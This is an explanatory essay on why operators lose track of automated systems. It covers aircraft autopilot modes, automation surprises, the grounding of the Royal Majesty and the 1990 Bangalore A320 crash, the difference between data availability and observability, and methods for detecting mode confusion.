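# Low observability in automated systems: why operators fall behind what the automation is doing

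## Supervising automation: modes, transitions and surprises

An automated system has low observability when the people supervising it must do a lot of mental work to find out what it is doing and what it will do next, even when the relevant data are on display. Operators of such systems tend to fall behind the automation, and often learn of a change only when the aircraft or machine starts to behave unexpectedly. Most of the research comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over much of the routine flying in the 1980s, but investigators have found similar problems in critical care medicine and, more recently, in cars.

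### From flying to supervising

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, but does not control the process by hand. The term is based on a comparison with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. It closes the control loop, meaning that it measures the process, compares the measurement with a target and makes the corrections. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

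The supervisor repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing should be a separate step because an operator who has noticed something odd still has to work out what the automation is doing before intervening.

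Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a machine. A driver changing gears by hand in city traffic is in the loop. Someone asleep while a coffee maker follows its timer is out of the loop. A supervisor is *on* the loop, with no direct control but with a duty to step in if something goes wrong. To supervise the coffee maker, you would have to stay awake, and you would need an indication of its current state, training in the order of its states, and some idea of when the next change was due.

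This difficulty predates the computerised cockpit. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves the operator with two tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it. Both draw on knowledge that people gain by controlling the process themselves. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have time to do this.

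Pilots went through this change as airlines bought "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose computer screens replaced many of the old dials. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, studied how pilots coped. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes the pilot as a system manager who controls the aircraft by instructing the automation. Earl Wiener, a University of Miami researcher, reports in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that physical work decreased, while planning, choosing among options and monitoring took more effort. He also found that the equipment worked as advertised and was very reliable. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, adds that accident rates fell as the new equipment came in. The criticism in this literature is therefore not about how well the automation flies.

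### An airliner's automatic flight system

Details differ between manufacturers, but the Boeing 737-300, the aircraft in Sarter and Woods's pilot survey, is a fair guide. The flight management computer is the central part of its flight management system. Pilots use the control display unit, a keyboard and small screen, to enter the points on their route and the altitudes and speeds for crossing them. The computer calculates a path through those points, and a map display shows the crew the path and the aircraft's progress along it.

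Pilots can also instruct the automation more quickly through the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons in front of both pilots. There they set single targets: a speed, a heading, an altitude, or a rate of climb or descent. Often they must also activate a mode that acts on the target, whereas a human co-pilot would understand what they meant without this second step. In a simulator study, Sarter and Woods saw several pilots enter a new target, leave out the second step, and then wonder why the aircraft did not respond.

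The autopilot carries out commands by moving the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle does so by setting engine thrust. What each one controls depends on the mode. In some descents, the autothrottle holds the speed while the autopilot holds the path. In others, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft descends at whatever rate is needed to keep the target speed.

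In cruise, pilots can leave nearly everything to the two most automatic modes, lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), which follow the programmed route from one target to the next. Near an airport, where controllers issue new headings and altitudes at short notice, pilots can switch to simpler modes such as Heading Select or Level Change, which capture and hold the values set on the mode control panel.

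The main flight display shows the modes in use as short codes, such as "LNAV" or "V/S" (for vertical speed). These codes, called flight mode annunciations, cover pitch, roll and thrust separately, along with the status of the autopilot. A code gives little more than the name of a mode, so to know what the aircraft is about to do, a pilot has to combine the codes with the target values on the mode control panel and the route on the map, and remember how each mode behaves.

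### Modes, mental models and surprises

A mode is a state in which the automation follows a particular set of rules and pursues particular targets. Adaptive cruise control has at least two modes. On an open road it holds the speed the driver set, and behind a slower vehicle it holds a gap. Suppose a driver sets 110 km/h on a motorway, comes up behind a truck doing 80, and follows it onto an exit ramp. When the truck turns off and leaves the road ahead clear, the cruise control returns to holding the set speed, and the car accelerates towards 110 in the middle of the ramp.

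The cruise control changed from holding a gap to holding a speed without the driver pressing anything. This is a mode transition, not a fault. The driver's mental model failed, meaning the working understanding that a person uses to interpret a system and predict it. The driver thought of the cruise control as "following the truck" and had stopped taking the set speed of 110 into account some minutes earlier.

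Airliners have many more modes than cars, and several kinds of event can trigger a transition. A pilot may select a new mode; the aircraft may reach a target, such as an assigned altitude, and level off; or the system may change mode to keep the aircraft inside a safety limit. Mode awareness is the ability to know the current mode and behaviour and to anticipate what will follow. Without it, pilots are liable to make mode errors, which are actions that would be right in one mode but are wrong in the current one. In one glass cockpit that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display. Targets of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, and the active display mode determines which one the aircraft will fly.

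Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, says that people build their mental models of a system entirely from what it displays, what they can see around them, and their instructions. After a pilot gives an automated system a command, only feedback can update the pilot's model. If the feedback is poor, the model becomes outdated even if the pilot has been careful.

An operator's model of the automation can also be wrong because nobody told them about part of the system. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues compare the pilot's model with the "machine model", the designers' account of how the system works. Several automated functions on the 737 MAX could move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that trims the nose up or down. If a faulty autopilot was trimming the nose down, pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor. If MCAS was doing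 it, pulling back did not stop the motor. MCAS was the flight-control software central to the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. A pilot who could not tell which function was moving the stabiliser could not predict what pulling back would do, so behaviour that the design fully determined looked random. The crew in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed.

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. A pilot who answered Sarter and Woods's survey described a typical one. Air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the 31,000 they had planned, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude in the flight management computer. Later, with VNAV, autopilot and autothrottle all engaged, the aircraft flew past the point where the display showed the descent should begin.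 Airspeed dropped from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out the cause. When they started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, repeatedly found the same sequence. A wrong input or an unnoticed mode change creates a gap between what the crew think the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The gap persists, sometimes for a long time, until the crew notice it, generally from the aircraft's behaviour, such as a missed descent or an altitude flown through, and seldom from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Most such events end harmlessly, but Barshi cites Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983, as an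 exception. Its crew had probably not recognised that their Boeing 747 was still in heading mode and had never switched to navigation mode.

### What pilots asked, and when surprises happen

Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Wiener became known for three questions he heard in these cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" A Flight Safety Foundation briefing note recasts the list as questions a pilot should be able to answer at any moment, including what the pilot has instructed the aircraft to do and whether it is doing it. Barshi and colleagues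 report that pilots still ask questions like Wiener's.

About 55 percent of the Boeing 757 pilots in Wiener's study who had more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. When Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots, roughly two-thirds agreed with the first and 45 percent with the second. Only 135 of the 887 pilots they contacted replied, and pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers are a poor estimate of how often surprises happen. They do show that surprises were not confined to a few weak pilots. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed 757/767 pilots at another airline a decade after Wiener and found attitudes remarkably stable.

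From this survey work, incident reports and simulator studies, Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

1. The automation acts on its own, without an immediately preceding instruction from the operator.
2. The operator's mental model has gaps about how the automation works in different situations.
3. Feedback about what the automation is doing, and what it will do next, is weak.

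The late descent meets all three conditions. The computer was supposed to begin the descent without further command, the crew did not realise that an old altitude entry could prevent it, and no display made this consequence clear before the aircraft passed the descent point. The danger is smaller when any one condition is absent. A household thermostat acts on its own all day, but its rules are so simple that hardly anyone misunderstands them. A gap in understanding also does less harm when the display reveals it early. Woods and Sarter drew this pattern from many cases, but the underlying studies did not vary the three conditions one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

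### "Human error" and "over-automation"

The idea developed as an alternative to two simpler explanations, one of which was human error. Woods and Sarter collected designers' reactions to evidence of trouble: the system had "performed as designed", the pilots' behaviour was "erratic", some people just could not cope with modern technology. *Perspectives on Human Error* finds the same reasoning in industry, transport and medicine. Statistics seemed to support this reasoning, since accident analyses list breakdowns in human performance as a contributor to about 70 or 75 percent of aviation mishaps. On this view, the remedy is retraining, more procedures, or fewer humans.

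The rival explanation was that engineers had automated too much. Wiener and Curry argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a function but whether they should. Norman blamed missing feedback rather than the amount of automation, citing incidents that included one with no automation at all. He argued that the worst kind of automation had middling intelligence, able to handle normal conditions but unable to keep people informed. Charles Billings's book, which argues for "human-centered automation", traces the main problems to complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity, according to its publisher's summary.

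Woods and Sarter rejected both labels and described surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. On their account, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes. They also warned that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" would only shift the blame.

They are right about the labels, but each of the older views is partly true. Experience does help. In the 737-300 survey, 72 percent of the pilots new to glass cockpits said the automation still surprised them, compared with 42 percent of those who had flown one before, though the second group had only 19 pilots. Sarter and Woods themselves recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, which supports part of the case against over-automation. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) finds the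 field still split between measuring an individual's thinking against a norm and treating understanding as spread across people and equipment. Unlike the older views, the feedback account predicts that better displays should reduce surprises even with the same pilots and the same autopilot.

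## Why data on a display is not the same as observability

Weak feedback may cause surprises, but showing operators more data often doesn't help, because the data were already on display. Reviewers who know how an accident ended tend to remark that everything the crew needed was in front of them, and to wonder why nobody put it together. Woods and Sarter treat that remark as a sign of a "going sour" accident, in which a crew and its automation turn a small, recoverable problem into a serious one over several steps.

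### What the word means

Data availability means only that data are present somewhere in some form. Observability, as Woods and Sarter use the word, is higher the less mental work an observer must do to get meaning from those data. It depends on the data, the observer and the circumstances, so a display has no fixed observability of its own. The code "V/S" may be clear to an instructor in a classroom but go unread by a pilot who is descending through cloud and talking to air traffic control.

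Which data are informative depends on the circumstances. An altitude of 5,000 feet is unremarkable over the sea but alarming among mountains. Woods and Sarter add that the relevant context includes people's goals and expectations, and how far they have got in working out a problem. A designer cannot know all of this in advance, which is one reason simply adding data tends to help less than expected.

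Woods and Sarter propose that a good set of displays helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A map passes this test if a pilot who glances at it to check the distance to the next point on the route also notices that the route beyond it turns the wrong way. Mode annunciations do badly on this test. One pilot told them that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it", and a display isn't much help to someone who has to suspect a change before finding it. They also report that instructing pilots to look harder, or to call out each change, is generally ineffective.

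### The same word in control theory

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán had already given "observability" a precise meaning for linear systems. A system is observable if someone could infer its internal state from its outputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both observable and controllable.

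For a system with no input, the standard form is

x′ = Ax,  y = Cx.

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that determine the system's future, and x′ is its rate of change. The matrix A describes how the state evolves. The measurements are y, and the matrix C describes which parts or combinations of the state the instruments measure. The system is observable if a record of y over some period is enough to work out x.

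Differentiating y = Cx gives y′ = CAx, then y″ = CA²x, and so on. Each derivative supplies more equations in the same unknown x. Stacking C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it provides n independent equations, enough to solve for n unknowns. Further derivatives add no independent equations, because the higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones.

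Take a vehicle moving along a line at constant speed. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, and the display shows only the position:

```
A = [0 1]     C = [1 0]     CA = [0 1]     stacked: [1 0]
    [0 0]                                           [0 1]
```

The rank is 2, so the system passes. The display does not need to show velocity, because velocity is the rate at which the displayed position changes. If the display showed only velocity, C would be [0 1], CA would be [0 0] and the rank would be 1. An operator could not then determine the vehicle's position from the display, however long they watched it.

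Kalman's condition guarantees that the velocity can be recovered in principle, but a person watching a position display has to do the differentiation. Consider a pilot in a steady descent whose only instrument is an altimeter that rounds to the nearest hundred feet. It shows 10,000 feet and, ten seconds later, 9,800. The pilot must remember the first reading, time the interval, subtract, and convert the result to 1,200 feet per minute. Because of the rounding, the true rate could be anywhere between 600 and 1,800. Adding a vertical speed indicator would not improve observability by Kalman's criterion, because the rank is already full, but it would save the pilot nearly all of this work.

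Designers of manual controls recognised the problem before Kalman's work. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) argued from experimental evidence that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler. They concluded that the machine should do enough of the work for the human to "act only as a simple amplifier". Supervising automation for hours is a different job from the short periods of activity their evidence covered, but the advice to leave the mathematics to the machine applies to both.

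A computer can also use Kalman's mathematics for the operator. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, recalls that test pilots were uncomfortable with an autopilot that had separated the stick from the control surfaces, because they could no longer feel what the aircraft was doing. He proposed letting the autopilot keep control of the surfaces while a computed estimate of the aircraft's state moved the stick, so that the pilot could feel that state through the stick without calculating anything.

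Software operations took its meaning of observability from control theory, as China and Goodwin note in *What is observability?*. In software, observability is how well a team can understand a system's internal state from its outputs, chiefly metrics, event logs and traces that follow one request through the system. In *Observability, insights, and automation*, an article that promotes IBM's monitoring products, Bailey, Wright and Boyette call a system highly observable if it puts out enough data to show how it is running. They also concede that the volume of data from such a system leads to "cognitive overload" in the people watching it. By Woods and Sarter's definition, a system that overwhelms its operators has low observability, even if its output is complete.

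### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The following evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes in detail what was on display and where.

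About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from an earlier position, its heading and its speed, but does not account for sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea from the east-northeast slowly pushed the ship off its route.

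The receiver first switched to dead reckoning at 12:52. Satellite data returned briefly at about 13:09, but shortly after 13:11 the receiver went back to dead reckoning and stayed there until the ship ran aground at 22:25 the next day, a little over 33 hours later. Elsewhere, the NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, which fits its own times only if counted from when the ship left the pier.

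The receiver did indicate the change. It gave a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, and then continuously displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The letters were much smaller than the position figures, on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch could spend most of the time. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

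The master required the officers to plot the ship's position every hour, and they took the coordinates from this screen on the receiver. They testified that they never saw the letters, although they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier occasions. The display plainly failed Woods and Sarter's test, because officers who read the coordinates did not notice the change of mode shown with them. Just after the grounding, when the crew had a reason to doubt the display, they checked the receiver and noticed the letters immediately, although the display was the same as before.

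The display at the central console did not perceptibly change when the position it showed switched from satellite-based to dead-reckoned. The receiver had marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. An officer at the console could not have worked out the mode, because the data needed to do so were missing there. Larger letters in the chart room would have made the receiver easier to read but would not have changed the console.

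The crew also had a backup alarm that could not work in this situation. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if its estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same heading and speed inputs, the two positions were almost identical. The alarm had usually sounded in earlier losses of GPS, so its silence on this voyage probably reassured the officers.

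Two other instruments could have revealed the problem to anyone who compared either one with the rest of the bridge equipment. A Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from land-based radio stations, gave the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. An automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which took its course data from the GPS receiver, alternately recorded headings of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship steered about 336.

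The NTSB attributed the grounding to more than the displays. Its finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none. More than an hour later he told the master he had seen a buoy that he had not seen, and he again did nothing when a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. Such reports are easy to recognize as signs of trouble, so low observability explains why the error went unnoticed for so long better than it explains the last two hours. The NTSB also concluded that a connected external alarm, or one that somebody had to silence, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. That seems likely, though officers who had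 seen "SOL" and "DR" during many brief dropouts may already have learned to pay little attention to them.

### Same data, different mental work

Cognitive scientists have a name for the dependence of mental work on form. The representation effect is the finding that the way a problem is presented changes the work needed to solve it, and Woods and Sarter describe it as fundamental and much reproduced. A simple number game illustrates it. Two players take turns choosing from the numbers 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this awkward, because they must keep adding up their own numbers and their opponent's. Now put the numbers in a square:

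```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three does, so the game is now noughts and crosses. The rules and possible moves haven't changed, but a player can now see a threat that previously took arithmetic to find.

Fred Hebert's *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, a post for the software company Honeycomb, shows a nineteenth-century painting twice, once as loose jigsaw pieces and once as an outline. The pieces contain the whole picture, but someone who has never seen the painting learns much more at a glance from the outline, which contains far less. Someone who already knows the painting may manage with the pieces because they have a mental model to guide the search. Strictly, this goes beyond the representation effect, because the two versions don't contain the same data. It suggests that leaving data out can raise observability,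 at the risk of omitting a detail that matters later.

Hebert's proposal avoids that risk by keeping the data and changing the labels. Honeycomb had three reliability targets for incoming data, organised around technical components, so a single failure could page an engineer three times or more. He suggests labelling all three targets "ingest", after what the customer is doing, and keeping the technical names as secondary detail.

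A poor display can make two very different situations look alike. On the *Royal Majesty*, the ship's receiver showed dead-reckoned coordinates in the same size and format as satellite coordinates. The NTSB compares the receiver with a cockpit display on the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. That display showed vertical speed and flight path angle in nearly the same way, and the pilots confused the two before the crash.

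A very good representation can be dangerous when the data behind it are wrong. The ship's radar screen showed the vessel's position on a detailed map, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". They could read at a glance where the navigation system placed the ship, which made it easy to stop asking whether the system was right. The map gave them little help in working out the ship's true position or how far to trust the position shown.

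### Transparency and situation awareness

Transparency is a design practice and situation awareness is a condition of a person, though people often use the two terms for roughly the same idea. Designers practise transparency by showing users a system's state, reasons and predictions. Situation awareness, under Mica Endsley's definition, which the NTSB uses, means perceiving one's environment, comprehending what is happening in it, and projecting how it will develop.

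Good situation awareness and transparency are both possible without high observability. An officer who compared the GPS with the Loran-C every hour would have known where the *Royal Majesty* was, and so would have had good situation awareness, but only through extra work that the displays did not reduce. A designer could make a system transparent by listing the reasons for its every action, but this could give users more text than they have time to read.

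In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) apply observability to automation, arguing that users need to see what it is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. They pair this with directability, the ability to redirect the automation smoothly. Without directability, an operator may understand exactly what is going wrong but have no choice except to switch the automation off and take over everything.

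### Can anyone measure it before an accident?

Low observability cannot explain why a crew missed something if the only evidence for it is that they missed it. Accident investigations are particularly prone to this circular reasoning because they start from a failure and work backwards. Norman's remark about information that was technically present also came after the event. To use low observability as an explanation, researchers need to be able to rate a display's observability before anyone has failed while using it.

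Some checks require no users. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out how each component of a system might fail and trace the consequences. The NTSB concluded that such an analysis would probably have revealed the shortcomings of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge. In model checking, a computer searches through a system's possible states. Researchers have used it to detect potential mode confusion, and it could in principle flag a console that looks the same in two different modes. Both methods are good at finding missing data, but neither measures the mental work of using the data that are there.

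Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, propose a "user information index" that designers can calculate in advance. Adapted from Kalman's rank condition, it is the number of dimensions of a system's state that a user could reconstruct and predict from a given display. Their example is a robot that moves along a line, carries a rotating camera, and must stay above a minimum speed. A display of acceleration alone scores 1 and is inadequate, because the user can't work out the speed without knowing the starting speed. A display of position alone scores 3, because differentiating position gives velocity and acceleration, and it counts as sufficient for the task. A speedometer scores only 2, although someone asked to keep the robot above a minimum speed would surely prefer it to the position display.

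Vinod and colleagues assume that the user can work out the derivatives and that someone else will make sure the information appears in a suitable form. They say that they address only information content. Within that limit, their index is useful. It identifies displays from which the user could never recover what the task requires, and they use it to search for the smallest adequate display because, they argue, too much data overwhelms people. But the index does not account for the mental work of recovering that information, which is the focus of Woods and Sarter's definition of observability.

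Measuring the work requires experiments with people. The definition suggests three measures: how often people detect a change, how long they take to notice it, and how accurately they predict what the automation will do next. Researchers could put trained officers on a simulated bridge, disconnect the GPS antenna without warning, and count how many notice before the ship is a mile off its route. They could also pause the simulation and ask the officers where the ship will be in an hour. Repeating the exercise with comparable officers and a different receiver display would show whether the display affected the results.

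Detection rates are the easiest of these to misread. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who had relied on their GPS for three years. Researchers who tell participants what to look for are no longer applying Woods and Sarter's test, which is about noticing the unexpected. A crew can also catch every change by staring at the screen, so a detection rate means little without a measure of effort, such as how well the crew performs a second task at the same time.

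Time to notice can't be recorded for operators who never notice, and leaving them out makes a bad display look good. The same delay also matters more in some settings than in others. Ten minutes is harmless in the open ocean but far too long in an aircraft near the ground. Prediction accuracy measures whether operators understand what the automation will do as well as what it is doing now, but asking them to predict can prompt them to think about something they would otherwise have ignored. An experienced operator may also predict well from memory while barely looking at the display, so researchers would need to know how well the same operator predicts without it.

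A result from any of these experiments applies only to the display, users and situation tested. A manufacturer could show that airline pilots catch a certain mode transition sooner with one display than with another, but could not certify the better one as observable for everyone. Kalman's condition uses two matrices to determine whether a system is observable, and no equally simple test is available for human observers. Comparing displays still avoids the circular reasoning, provided the researchers state in advance which display will do better.

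## How automation changes mode without a direct command

Mode transitions are a good place to look for low observability before an accident, because engineers can list them from the design. For each transition, they can ask what the operator did to cause it and what the display showed at the time. Indirect mode changes, which no operator directly selected, are the hardest to follow.

### Where transitions come from

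Sarter and Woods trace mode transitions to operator input, programmed targets and protection limits. Targets and protection limits change the mode without an immediate command, but operator input can also change it indirectly. Many controls set a target and, in certain circumstances, also change the mode. A pilot who turns a knob to enter a new altitude may only want to store it for later, but the aircraft may start to fly differently at once. The pilot caused this transition but did not choose the resulting mode, so it is indirect. Feary, a human-factors researcher at NASA, lists "moded inputs", controls that do different things at different times, among the design features that make automation difficult to operate. The list also includes armed behaviours, automatic behaviours, inhibited inputs and similar feedback.

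Early automated systems rarely posed this problem because they had few modes and changed mode only in response to the operator. Each function had one overall mode setting, so designers could reserve a single place on the display for it. Feedback came quickly, so an operator who pressed the wrong button could usually see the effect and correct the error. Sarter and Woods point out that losing track of the mode in such a system did no harm until the operator acted on the mistaken belief.

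As designers added modes, these protections disappeared. Airliners acquired at least five methods of changing altitude. Modes affected one another, and their indications were spread over several displays. An early mistake might have no visible effect for a long time. Pilots could now go wrong by doing nothing, because the mode could change while they were busy with something else or because the other pilot had changed a setting.

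Incident reports give only a rough idea of how much trouble these mode changes cause. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, classed only 10 of 234 surprises reported by US airline crews as unexpected mode changes. But they separately counted events that altered the aircraft's speed or path, and some of those may have begun with a mode change.

### The crash at Bangalore

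On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed on a golf course about 2,800 feet short of the runway at Bangalore, in clear weather. Of the 146 people aboard, 92 died, including both pilots. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft or its engines. The pilot in the left seat was flying by hand while autothrust controlled the engines. A check pilot in the right seat was supervising him and operating the flight control unit, Airbus's version of the mode control panel.

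The aircraft was in a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which keeps the engines at idle and relies on lowering the nose to maintain speed. This is an efficient way to come down from a height. On final approach, though, an aircraft normally needs some thrust to hold its speed on a shallow path to the runway. Sarter and Woods list three ways in which a pilot could activate the mode:

- selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob
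- pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called EXPEDITE
- selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was in altitude acquisition, the mode that levels it off at a target

Pilots select OPEN DESCENT directly only by pulling the altitude knob. Selecting a lower altitude during altitude acquisition also activates the mode, which is especially deceptive because at other times a pilot can turn the knob to a new altitude and nothing happens until they pull it.

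In Sarter and Woods's account, the aircraft had entered altitude acquisition because it was within 200 feet of its previous target, and the pilot must not have realised this. An aircraft crosses 200 feet in 8 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, or in 12 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at Bangalore. If a pilot turned the knob just before entering that 200-foot zone, only the displayed target altitude would change, but the same turn a few seconds later would idle the engines.

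*Airbus A320-231*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses flight recorder data and the official inquiry to give a cause for each mode change on the approach.

| Seconds before impact | Mode change | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| More than 83 | OPEN DESCENT to altitude acquisition | Aircraft approached its 4,600-foot target |
| About 80 | Altitude acquisition to vertical speed | Pilot selected vertical speed |
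| 38 | Vertical speed to altitude acquisition | Aircraft approached a new target, probably 3,300 feet |
| 35 | Altitude acquisition to OPEN DESCENT | Pilot changed a setting on the flight control unit |
| 7 | Idle thrust to full thrust | Low-speed protection |

The crew clearly intended only one of these five changes, the selection of vertical speed. The low-speed protection worked, but the engines needed about 8 seconds to accelerate from idle and the aircraft hit the ground after 7 seconds.

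The same data show that the 200-foot boundary was not fixed. The aircraft began to acquire 4,600 feet at about 5,000, 400 feet above that altitude, and later began to acquire 3,300 at about 3,500. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, explain that the altitude at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's energy, that crews cannot set it, and that only some aircraft announce it. A pilot who had memorised "200 feet" would therefore have misjudged the start of capture on some approaches.

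Official accounts of the crash differ from Sarter and Woods's in three respects. First, nobody established how OPEN DESCENT came on. Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the cause could not be identified, but he considered one explanation probable. Thirty-five seconds before impact, the flying pilot had asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute. The check pilot might then have turned the altitude knob instead of the vertical speed knob beside it, and so selected an altitude of 700 feet, far below the runway. Bhat recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that rolled up and down. The Indian government accepted his report but went further, saying that the check pilot had most probably made this mistake.

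The check pilot may instead have begun dialling up to 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, and then turned the knob back too far. The flying pilot had twice asked for 6,000 without getting it, and the aircraft could not have entered OPEN DESCENT with that altitude set. In both versions, the check pilot selected a lower altitude during acquisition, as Sarter and Woods say. But if he mistook the altitude knob for the vertical speed knob and also pulled it, he selected OPEN DESCENT directly, whether or not the aircraft was in the acquisition zone.

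The accounts also disagree about when the crew noticed. Sarter and Woods put the discovery 10 seconds before impact, but on the cockpit recording the check pilot remarks "You are descending on idle open descent, ha, all this time" 24 seconds before impact. The recording is better evidence, and it changes the lesson of the crash. The mode change had gone unmentioned for 11 of the 35 seconds available, which was a serious loss, but by Bhat's estimate the crew could still have saved themselves by pushing the thrust levers forward within about the next 14 seconds.

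The pilots spent those seconds on the flight directors, which display steering guidance. Switching off both would have returned the autothrust to holding the target speed. The flying pilot switched his off, and the check pilot remarked that his own was still on. It stayed on, so the engines stayed at idle. The pilots had read the mode's name but did not act on what it meant for their speed. Neither mentioned airspeed as it fell from 132 knots to 106.

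Sarter and Woods also write that the automation used an excessive rate of descent to maintain speed without power. That would fit an aircraft on autopilot, but this pilot was flying by hand. According to the FAA, the aircraft descended at only 600 to 1,000 feet per minute for most of the time after the engines went to idle, and its speed steadily dropped. Bangalore is still a good example of how a small input can have a large effect at a bad moment, but it is a weaker example of a crew failing to see a mode change, because this crew saw the change and could still have recovered.

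### Comparing a machine with its user's model

Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for finding such traps in a design. They describe the machine as a state diagram, in which arrows between states show the transitions and are labeled with the events that cause them. Some events are user actions, and others, such as reaching a speed, happen without the user.

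A second diagram represents the user. It contains the states the user can distinguish by looking at the display and the transitions the user has learned to expect. It can be much smaller than the machine's diagram because the user doesn't need to know everything. The analyst decides which differences matter for the task, such as whether the driver or the cruise control controls a car's speed.

The analyst then runs the two diagrams together. They start in matching states, each event moves both of them, and the analyst records every pair of states that can result. Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of problem:

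- An **error state** is one in which the user's diagram puts the machine in one condition when it is really in another.
- A **blocking state** is one in which the user can trigger a transition that is missing from the user's diagram.
- An **augmenting state** is one in which the user's diagram contains a transition that the machine will not make.

If none of these can occur, the display and the training together contain enough information for the task.

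*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car surged into an intersection, which luckily was empty.

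Suppose a driver is going 60 mph with his foot on the accelerator and the cruise control switched on. He may never have set a speed, or he may have set 40 and be overriding it. The controls look the same either way, and this car has no indicator to show which is true. When he lifts his foot, the car will keep slowing down if he never set a speed, but the cruise control will take over at 40 if he set it there. The same action can therefore lead to two different modes, and even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't predict which one without remembering whether he set a speed earlier.

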